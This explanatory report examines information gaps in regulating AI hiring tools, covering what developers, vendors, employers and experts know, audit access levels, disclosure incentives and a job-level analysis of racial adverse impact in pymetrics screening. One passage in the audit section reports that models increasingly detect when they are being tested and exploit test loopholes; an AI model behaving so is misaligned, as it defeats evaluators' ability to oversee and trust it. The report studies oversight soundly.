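# The information gap between AI developers and domain experts, and its effect on regulation

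## Who knows what about an AI hiring tool

The information gap in AI regulation has two parts. The builders of an AI system know more about it than the outsiders who must judge it, but they lack knowledge of the field where it is used. Regulators need companies to supply the facts about a system and people who know the field to explain what those facts mean for workers, patients or pupils. Hiring is an unusually well documented example. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) chose it for *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* because researchers have recorded the harms of biased hiring, several companies often contribute to one system, and European and American lawmakers have begun to regulate it. They put the number of commercial AI tools for human resources at more than 250.

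A hypothetical logistics company advertises for warehouse supervisors and receives 200 applications, 100 from men and 100 from women. It subscribes to a résumé-screening tool. The company that sells the tool (the vendor) pays for access to a general-purpose AI model that another company (the developer) trained. Such a model can do many tasks, including some its developer never planned for. For each applicant, the vendor's software sends the model the job advertisement, the résumé and a page of written instructions, including one to look for "steady career progression". The model returns a score out of 100 and a short explanation. The software ranks the applicants by score, and the logistics company (the deployer, since it uses the tool on people) interviews the 90 who score above a cut-off that its recruiter chose.

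The company is invented, but the arrangement is probably common. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues suppose that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models for hiring without adapting them. They also mention anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do so without their employer's approval.

### What each party can see

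Suppose one of the 110 rejected applicants asks whether the tool treated her fairly. The recruiter can look up her score but cannot explain how the tool produced it. The vendor can read the instructions it wrote, though it has never seen the data used to train the model. The developer has that data but may not know that its model is ranking warehouse supervisors.

Sharma and Molamohammadi's table lists what applicants, vendors, deployers, regulators and auditors control and what they lack. The version below adapts it to this case and adds developers and domain experts. The developer row follows Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare. A domain expert knows the field where people use the system. In hiring, this could be an ethicist, employment lawyer, work psychologist or worker advocate.

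| Party | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the safety problems that arose in development, the results of internal tests | Which employers use the model and for which jobs; what those jobs require; why a given résumé gets a given score |
| Vendor | Its own instructions, scoring and ranking design | The model's training data; how recruiters use the scores; how the people hired turn out |
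| Deployer | The job, the applicants, its own cut-off, whom it hired | How the tool produces a score; whether high scorers do the job better |
| Applicant | Her own record and the outcome | The scoring method and filtering criteria; sometimes, that software screened her at all |
| Domain expert | What the job demands, what discrimination law asks, how recruiters behave | The system's data, design and test results; often, how to read them |
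| Regulator | The law, the complaints it receives, whatever its powers let it demand | The technical detail of the system; what happens outside its jurisdiction |

These are typical positions. A large employer with its own data scientists will know more about a tool than the table suggests, and a regulator's knowledge depends on its staff, legal powers and budget. Sharma and Molamohammadi worked from published research and legal texts and did not survey companies, so their evidence supports the general pattern better than any single cell in the table. They stress a mismatch between responsibility and knowledge. US discrimination law holds the employer responsible for its hiring, yet the employer often receives only a high-level summary of the tool. The vendor controls the scoring but knows little about how it performs at a particular workplace. They think even full cooperation might not be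 enough when a tool combines parts from several companies.

### A gap in both directions

An employment lawyer who reviews the logistics company's tool sees only what the vendor agrees to show her, which may be anything from a handful of sample scores to full documentation. Even if she has the written instructions, she cannot tell how closely the model follows them.

The builders have a blind spot too. To an engineer, "steady career progression" may look like a neutral sign of quality. An employment lawyer would ask whether a warehouse supervisor needs it, a worker advocate would point to parents and carers with gaps in their careers, and a work psychologist would want evidence that it predicts good supervision. An engineer would not learn to ask these questions by reading the software line by line.

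Assumptions about how recruiters work can also be wrong in other settings. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a paper that proposes a résumé-screening system, describes recruiters who hire for an applicant's potential and fit with the organisation. In Japan they often assess these through open-ended questions, such as what the applicant was most committed to as a student. A tool that matches skills to a job description can make little use of the answers, and the paper cautions that existing screening methods may not transfer well to this kind of hiring.

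*AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (2024), a policy brief by Oduro and Kneese from the research institute Data & Society, describes two crashes of self-driving test vehicles. US investigators found that both vehicles had appropriate technical safety measures, but the human operators rarely used them or used them hesitantly. The counterpart in hiring would be a recruiter who can overrule a score but never does. Oduro and Kneese argue that governments should employ more social scientists, and they rely more on cases than on measurement. But the crashes do show that engineers can meet a technical specification and still misjudge how people will behave around the system.

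### Withheld, untranslated and unproduced information

Missing information comes in three kinds, and each needs a different remedy.

Some information is known but withheld. The logistics company's vendor, for example, knows about the line on career progression but leaves it out of the sales brochure. Companies across the industry also withhold information. Castleman and colleagues repeat an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank candidates, but qualify it with "allegedly". They found no reliable figures on how many rely on unadapted general-purpose models, which they blame on "business secrecy". Companies can have legitimate reasons for withholding information. Bengio and colleagues list protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and security, but note that secrecy can also hide problems such as the use of unlicensed training data. A duty to disclose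 can address this kind of information gap.

Information can also be untranslated, meaning that a reader has it but lacks the knowledge to interpret it. An example is a personnel manager who receives forty pages of model test results. Oduro and Kneese warn that assessments which only technical experts can decipher do little for accountability. AI developers can have the same difficulty with documents about hiring. Since 1978 the US government has had Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which apply when a hiring procedure has an adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The employer must then produce a validation study, which is evidence that the procedure measures or predicts job performance. Depending on the type of study, the documentation has 19, 25 or 34 "essential" elements.

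Those counts come from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law. Quoting the legal scholar Gail Heriot, the office called the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer and mentioned a popular 192-page guide to them. The office wanted to eliminate the requirements, so it had reason to emphasize their difficulty. Still, although anyone can read the Guidelines, a software engineer without training in work psychology would struggle to apply them, and publishing more text would not help.

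Unproduced information is information that nobody has, sometimes because nobody ran the test. The Office of Legal Counsel observed that an employer often does not know whether its procedures have an adverse impact until it studies them. The logistics company could find this out in an afternoon from its own records. It is harder to establish whether the tool picks better supervisors, and Castleman and colleagues think it is unclear whether AI companies offer any guarantee on this point that an outsider could verify.

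They therefore built a test. They took 186 real job advertisements in 25 categories and used AI models to write a résumé for each job that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing some of those qualifications and stronger ones by adding some that the advertisement listed as preferred, so that one candidate in each pair was better by construction. They also wrote pairs with equal qualifications that differed in wording and in signs of race and gender, where a sound screener should decline to choose. They tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. One of the better performers, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the stronger candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs. Many models did worse, and models did not reliably decline to choose between equal candidates. In some occupations, including software engineering, some models favoured Black and women candidates.

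Larger and newer models did better, so the scores will become outdated. A high score would also prove less than it seems to, because real applicants rarely differ as neatly as those in the test. Castleman and colleagues treat success on their test as necessary but not sufficient. The more lasting result is that outsiders could run such a test without the developers' training data or any employer's hiring records.

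Other information is missing because no one yet has the science to produce it. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input to a model leads to a particular output. If the rejected applicant asks why she scored 61 and her neighbour scored 74, the developer has no reliable answer to disclose.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The afternoon's work at the logistics company would consist of two divisions. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom a hiring process recommends or advances. Of the 100 men who applied, 50 went forward, a rate of 0.50. Of the 100 women, 40 did, a rate of 0.40. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

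0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The logistics company's ratio is exactly 0.8. If one fewer woman had gone forward, it would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

That sensitivity is one reason to treat the rule as a rough screen. If men and women had the same underlying chance of advancing, luck would still produce a gap of ten or more people between two groups of 100 about one time in six. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same two rates, the gap would be 100 people, and luck would produce one at least that large less than once in 100,000 tries. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases. It also doesn't measure whether applicants were qualified, so a tool that ranked them at random could pass.

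Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, sets a three-step test for discrimination, which the Office of Legal Counsel lays out from the statute. The person complaining must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact (another term for adverse impact). The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. No ratio settles any of these steps, so Sharma and Molamohammadi's description of the four-fifths rule as "a legally established standard" could mislead readers into thinking it is the legal test. The information gap makes the first step hard for a rejected applicant, who must show that the tool itself causes the disparate impact while the vendor holds the details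 of the scoring.

The rule's official standing in the United States is also in doubt. In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results regardless of intent and so push employers to make decisions by race. According to the Justice Department's summary, the opinion holds that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. This is the current administration's view, and it is contested. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims.

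Agencies have nonetheless begun to act on it. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, though it kept the requirement that selection practices be job-related. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them too. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review reported on the agenda. If the lighter standard prevails, employers will have less legal reason to commission validation studies, and less of the information regulators want about hiring tools will be produced.

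### The evidence dilemma

Employers' incentives are only part of the explanation for missing information. Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties that general-purpose AI creates for policymakers into four categories:

- Gaps in scientific understanding: researchers cannot reliably explain a model's outputs, and tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use.
- Information asymmetries: developers keep much of what they know private, and at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, outsiders cannot build their own to check.
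- Market failures: competition rewards speed over testing, and much of the harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller.
- Institutional design and coordination challenges: major laws take years to write while models improve from month to month, and some public bodies struggle to build the technical skill to keep up.

The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition included, so applying these categories to hiring extends its argument. They fit reasonably well. Withheld information is a clear case of asymmetry. Untranslated information is largely an institutional problem, since an agency with the right staff could understand what it receives. Information goes unproduced because of immature science and a market in which a bad score harms the rejected applicant, while the vendor and the employer would have to pay for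 the test that might expose it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the scientific gaps and the asymmetries create an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for firm evidence, harm may occur in the meantime. For example, a city that orders every employer to report impact ratios today may entrench a measure that random ranking could satisfy. If it instead holds out for a full account of how models score résumés, it could wait many years while the tools keep rejecting people.

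The choice is less stark for hiring tools than for some of the risks that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, such as help with biological weapons. Employers can calculate selection rates from records they already hold, and Castleman and colleagues tested validity with public job advertisements. A regulator can order such calculations and tests without waiting for anyone to explain how a model works internally.

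A regulator can also give up evidence it already has. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which large employers state the race and sex of their workforce, arguing that the burden on employers and the agency outweighs the benefit. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (2026) had reported a month earlier that the plan had cleared White House review. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they give the agency regular data on who works at each large employer without depending on complaints.

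## What outside assessors are not shown

What an auditor, regulator, researcher or journalist can learn about a hiring tool depends on how much of it the company opens up. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) asked what kind of access an outsider needs for a meaningful audit (a structured check against a stated standard). They compared access to a system's training data, training procedure, design and finished model. Hiring audits also draw on records of real decisions. More access is usually better, but each kind helps answer different questions, and an assessor who has the training data may still be unable to test the tool.

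### Output-only access

An assessor with output-only access can send a system inputs and see its answers, but cannot see its data, design or internal workings. Anyone who uses ChatGPT has this level of access. To test the logistics company's résumé-screening tool, an assessor could write 300 pairs of résumés, identical except that one in each pair includes a two-year break from work. If the résumés with the break scored clearly lower on average, the break would be the cause, because nothing else differed. That result would support the claim that the tool marks people down for career breaks. The assessor would still know little about whom the company rejects in practice, because that also depends on who applies and where the recruiter sets the cut-off.

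Cen and Alur consider output-only access the minimum that any auditor should have. Models built with the same data and design can still behave differently, so only tests of the finished model give direct evidence about the system that applicants face. Such tests expose no code or data, and an auditor can run them before the tool goes on sale. They also still work if the vendor switches to another model, as long as the tool still takes résumés as input and produces scores.

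Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, describes tests the campaign group ran in January and February on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group created ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten invented candidates with the same CV, and sent one candidate to each advertisement. It then sent all ten candidates to a single advertisement, and repeated the exercise for a legal officer. Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

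The group also asked ChatGPT to write a CV using the language of the job description. This CV left out the names of employers and universities that were in the human-written one, yet both platforms tended to score it higher.

One pair of unequal scores is enough to prove that a tool is inconsistent, even in an exercise this small. But two job titles are too few to show how often either platform misjudges applicants in general. Manatal also describes its AI features as a beta that may change, so it may score applicants differently by now.

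The tests could not show why the scores changed. General-purpose models often pick among likely words partly at random, which can give the same CV a different score each time. A platform might also handle duplicate applications differently, or a vendor might have edited its instructions to the model between runs. Talenteria says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, but Privacy International could not tell whether the company also has its own model. The remedy depends on the cause. A vendor could reduce random variation by averaging several scores, but that would not fix a flaw in the instructions.

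An audit that finds no fault is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies with the rules, enough bad results can overturn that presumption. Good results don't prove it, because the tool may still mishandle a kind of résumé that nobody tested.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the broader case against relying on "black-box" (output-only) access. They argued that auditors can search for failures more effectively if they can see a model's internals, and can better target their tests if they can read the company's documents and internal test results. Later that year, Cen and Alur accepted that output tests may not explain an individual decision or show a company how to fix a fault, but they still thought that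 auditors often do not need access to the whole training process.

Later evidence has strengthened the case for showing assessors more than a model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Their concern is that testers might miss dangerous capabilities, and a model that screens résumés is less likely to detect a test when the test résumé looks like any other. Still, Cen and Alur's statement that output tests are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice now looks too strong, although they do list manipulation of audits among the unsolved problems.

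### Documentation

Documentation is what a company has written down about its system, such as the instructions, the design, the intended uses and the tests it ran. An assessor can learn in a minute from documentation what might take months to isolate through output tests. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 ranked posts with a formula that gave a "reaction", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider who had seen the formula could have questioned it at the start.

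A plain description of how a system's parts fit together is also useful. Cen and Alur imagine a tool that sorts each applicant into a job category, sends the résumé to a scoring program for that category and then applies a cut-off. An employment lawyer could follow this without reading code, and might ask what happens if the first step puts a warehouse supervisor in the clerical category.

A vendor's documents can support claims about its intentions and procedures, such as that it told the model to reward steady careers or compared scores for men and women before release. They cannot show how the tool behaves, and they contain only what the company chose to record. They often say least about what an employer most needs to know. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores the documentation of 39 models. For 38 of them, the provider did not say which kinds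 of AI system the model is suited to. For 15, the provider described no measures to reduce bias. An employer wondering whether one of these models is fit to screen résumés would usually find no answer in its documents.

### Records of real decisions

Selection rates can be calculated only from the scores, cut-offs and outcomes of real applicants. At the logistics company, these data support the claim that women advanced at four-fifths of the men's rate. They can also show whether the recruiter ever overruled a score.

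An assessor cannot tell from the records alone what caused the difference. Suppose that 30 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men had never supervised anyone. The gap might come from this difference in experience, from the instruction about career progression, or from both. An assessor who could also query the tool could resubmit the women's résumés with the career breaks filled in and count how many more passed the cut-off.

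Assessors also cannot tell from the records whether high scorers make better supervisors, because an employer learns how people perform only if it hires them. If the logistics company hires 12 of its 90 interviewees, it will have performance reviews for those 12, all of whom scored above the cut-off, and none for the 110 people the tool screened out. The reviews would therefore not reveal whether the tool was turning away excellent supervisors.

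### Training data and model internals

Some vendors train their own scoring model on past hiring decisions. An assessor who sees that data can check how many of the people hired were women and whether the "good" examples merely repeat the choices of earlier recruiters. If the record is biased, the assessor can warn that the tool may reproduce the bias. The assessor still could not tell from the data how the finished tool behaves because, as Cen and Alur note, many different models can come from the same data. The logistics company's vendor, which uses a developer's model, could not provide even this data.

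Smaller disclosures about data can still help. Developers commonly publish a single cutoff date for a model's training data, but Cen and Alur note that the model's knowledge of some subjects may be older than that date suggests. This would matter to a recruiter whose tool had to recognise a newly introduced safety certificate.

Assessors can have different levels of access to a model's internals. At the lowest level, they see the probability the model assigned to each possible answer before it gave one. If a score of 61 was only slightly more likely than a score of 74, luck played a large part in the applicant's rejection. The same information could help explain the unequal scores that Privacy International found. At the highest level, assessors also see the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Cen and Alur compare seeing only a model's outputs to crash-testing a car, and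 having access to the weights to inspecting every component as well.

An assessor with access to the weights of a tool that scores applicants could look for an internal signal that tracks an applicant's sex and test whether suppressing it changes the scores. That would support a claim about how the tool reaches its results, though researchers still cannot fully explain any one score. The weights would not reveal the vendor's intent, which matters in much of US law. An assessor would have to look for evidence of that in emails and meeting notes.

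Few vendors open their source code to outside researchers, as pymetrics did. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download but may still withhold other material. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose from one release to the next, treats the availability of weights separately from access to training data, code and technical documents.

### How much leading developers disclose

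The most systematic measure of what developers make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third and latest edition, which scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 reported on themselves. For the other six, the researchers collected public information, used an AI agent to find material they might have missed, and checked its findings by hand.

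| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

The drop from 58 probably overstates the change, because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it withheld both figures in 2025. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down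 from 74% a year earlier.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Six of the 13, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, and a model that has already seen the answers will look better than it is. Two indicators cover disclosure of the main outside products built on a model and its largest business customers. Without that information, a regulator cannot tell from public sources which hiring tools depend on which model.

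The Index measures whether companies publish information, not whether that information is true. It covers developers rather than vendors of hiring tools, so it cannot show how open those vendors are. It does show how little even a willing vendor could tell an employer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can show an outsider far more than it shows the public. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) ("RSI" refers to AI that improves itself) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal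 models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same files might have reached a different view.

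The chair of the UK House of Commons business and trade committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, called the material highly commercially sensitive and declined to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

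The same access still let METR check part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, which it could not have done from public documents alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and it disagreed with Anthropic publicly even though it depends on the company for access. Legislators trying to decide which of them is right can read METR's judgement but see only part of the evidence.

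### The unravelling argument

Economic theory suggests that companies with good results would publish them even if no law required it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that if sellers can prove the quality of what they sell, buyers' suspicion of silence can force nearly all of them to disclose it, an effect economists call unravelling.

Suppose four vendors sell hiring tools with impact ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and employers prefer a higher ratio. Employers know that these are the four figures but do not know which vendor has which. If every vendor stays silent, employers assume the average for each:

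(0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65) ÷ 4 = 0.80

The vendors at 0.95 and 0.85 are better than that, so they publish. Employers now know that the two silent vendors have the two lowest figures:

(0.75 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.70

The vendor at 0.75 therefore publishes as well. Only the worst vendor is still silent, and employers can infer that its ratio is 0.65.

The argument assumes that employers can trust a published figure, but they usually cannot check it. An impact ratio depends on who applied and where the recruiter set the cut-off, so one tool can have a different ratio at every customer. The vendor at 0.65 might find a single customer where the ratio was 0.90 and advertise that. Once employers expect this, they will discount every figure, and the vendor at 0.95 will gain much less by publishing.

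It also assumes that vendors know their own results. Imagine eight vendors, two at each of the four ratios, and suppose that only one of each pair has ever done the calculation. The four untested vendors have nothing to publish, and their average is 0.80. The tested vendors at 0.95 and 0.85 publish as before. Employers then face six silent vendors whom they cannot tell apart:

(4 × 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.65) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.77

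The tested vendors at 0.75 and 0.65 now look better if they say nothing, so the unravelling stops early and the two known results below the four-fifths threshold stay hidden.

Finally, publishing has to carry little risk, and a hiring vendor faces legal exposure. A published ratio of 0.75 would give a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, and would worry any employer considering the tool. Even a good figure invites questions about groups the vendor left out. Suppose each of the original four vendors considers this risk as bad as losing 0.12 from its ratio. The vendor at 0.95 still publishes, since it gains 0.15 over the average of 0.80. The other three then average 0.75. The vendor at 0.85 would gain only 0.10 by publishing, so it does not publish, and neither do the two below it. A vendor may be safest if it never calculates the ratio, because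 a court cannot make it hand over a figure that does not exist.

The Index is closer to these versions than to the simple one. Five of the largest developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics developers are most secretive about. Developers that sell mainly to businesses did much better, and earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing information about data, computing power and other resources. Business customers may ask harder questions and be better able to check the answers, but the sample included only four such developers, so this is only suggestive.

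The law can affect whether an AI provider has a reason to disclose evidence about its system. Cen and Alur point out that a provider has no incentive to supply evidence if the auditor presumes the system compliant until shown otherwise, but if the auditor presumes it noncompliant, the provider has to supply enough evidence to change the auditor's mind. A US discrimination claim starts with a presumption of compliance, and the rejected applicant bears the burden of proving otherwise.

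### The case for secrecy

Companies have real reasons to hold information back. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and a vendor that had to publish it could lose its advantage to a competitor that hadn't paid to develop it. Broad access can also help attackers find weaknesses. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, notes that developers may cite safety, security and privacy to justify limited transparency, especially in systems where several AI agents work together.

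Applicants also have an interest in secrecy. Decision records contain their employment histories and sometimes their race or a disability, and few applicants expected an auditor to read them. European data protection law requires any processing of personal data to be necessary and proportionate. Removing names may not prevent identification when a file describes the only woman who applied for a particular job in a small town.

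Disclosure can also spoil a test. If the vendor announced that its tool rewards steady career progression, applicants would rewrite their résumés to show it. Auditors also need to keep their test résumés secret, because a vendor that saw them in advance could adjust the tool to pass them. But the worry about applicants is a weaker reason to hide scoring rules than it seems. Privacy International got higher scores without inside knowledge by using a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job description.

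Most of these reasons count more against publishing information than against showing it to an assessor bound to confidentiality. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to models that developers run inside their own companies. It covers what a developer should disclose about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, weighs the benefits and risks of each disclosure, and is intended for both public documents and private reports to regulators. A similar division would suit hiring tools. An assessor could see the scoring instructions and the applicants' files in confidence. The impact ratio could be public, since it reveals little about how a tool works and, for all but the smallest groups, nothing about any one applicant.

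As White conceded, confidential access requires people outside the arrangement to trust the assessor. They cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.

### Examining an algorithm and examining a recruiter

An employer that gave up its screening tool would go back to human recruiters, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can be easier to examine than a person. A recruiter who rejects a woman may give a false reason or may not know the real one. With an algorithm, an investigator can look at the data it learned from and the outcome its designers chose for it to predict, then change one fact about an applicant and rerun the decision. The argument depends on the law making companies keep these materials and let investigators see them.

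Cen and Alur make the same comparison on practical grounds. To test human hiring this way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved, give them a set of applications and watch them decide. That would be slow and expensive, and the recruiters could behave better than usual while being watched.

The argument by Kleinberg and colleagues best fits the algorithms they had in mind, which a company trains to predict a chosen outcome such as sales or length of service. A general-purpose model that follows a page of instructions has no such target for an investigator to inspect. Its scores may also vary from one run to the next, as they did on the platforms that Privacy International tested. An investigator can still submit the same résumé 1,000 times and measure the variation, which nobody could do with a recruiter.

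However, few employers leave the whole decision to software. At the logistics company, the recruiter chose the cut-off and will choose among the 90 people who passed it. Full access to the tool would not show an assessor the recruiter's reasons for either choice.

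## What hiring experts see that developers miss

An assessor with full access to a vendor's records can still miss racial disparities by pooling results across jobs. Researchers at pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring tests, used the company's data to compare how often its models recommended people of different races, and reported no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US discrimination standards. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) later analysed about 4.2 million applications to the same vendor and found a similar overall result. But when it repeated the comparison one job at a time, as an employment lawyer would, many jobs showed adverse impact against Black or Asian applicants.

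### How pymetrics screened applicants

pymetrics built 16 online games to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Employers sent their applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 of them. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the gameplay of at least 50 people who already did the job, which it contrasted with random profiles from its own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counted as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend".

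The data cover 3,372,132 people who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read them all, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. Each applicant had a single ID across all employers, so the researchers could follow one person from company to company, which is impossible with a single employer's records.

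### Pooled and separate selection rates

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

That figure pools jobs that have nothing to do with one another. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, asks readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

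| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.40 |
| Both jobs pooled | 340 of 500 (68%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | 0.82 |

In the pooled row, White applicants have the lower recommendation rate, but their ratio of 0.82 is not low enough to be flagged. Someone who saw only that row might conclude that the tool slightly favours Black applicants. Black applicants' pooled rate is high because four in five of them applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends most people. For the finance job, the tool recommended Black applicants at two-fifths the rate of White applicants.

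US guidelines apply the comparison to each job because they are meant to detect discrimination by a particular employer, and nobody applies to all of a vendor's clients at once. Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked at each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions in the comparison for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. These included some of the more popular jobs, so they received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from that group. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74% of their applications.

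Stanford HAI's summary gives the first of those shares as 26% of Black applicants, but the paper's figure is a share of applications. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one such position. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

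Sorting the positions into broad occupations was not enough to reveal the problem. The combined ratios stayed above 0.8 in management, sales and most other fields, and fell below it only in architecture and engineering. pymetrics had also tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and the games contained no overt information about race.

The job-by-job approach comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which are public. The vendor's researchers had the data and the text of the rule, so this is a case of untranslated information. The same mistake could happen elsewhere, because New York City's official example of a hiring audit also appears to merge data from different employers.

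### Ruling out luck

Small groups can produce large gaps by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues flagged a position only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant. They used a standard test for comparing two rates:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The bottom half of the formula measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck. In the finance job above, the tool recommended 220 of 500 people, so p is 0.44:

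z = (0.20 − 0.50) ÷ √[0.44 × 0.56 × (1/100 + 1/400)] ≈ −5.4

If both groups had the same underlying chance, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about one time in 20, so this gap is very unlikely to be luck. With a tenth as many applicants (2 of 10 Black and 20 of 40 White), the impact ratio would still be 0.40, but z would be only −1.7, so the researchers would not have flagged that job.

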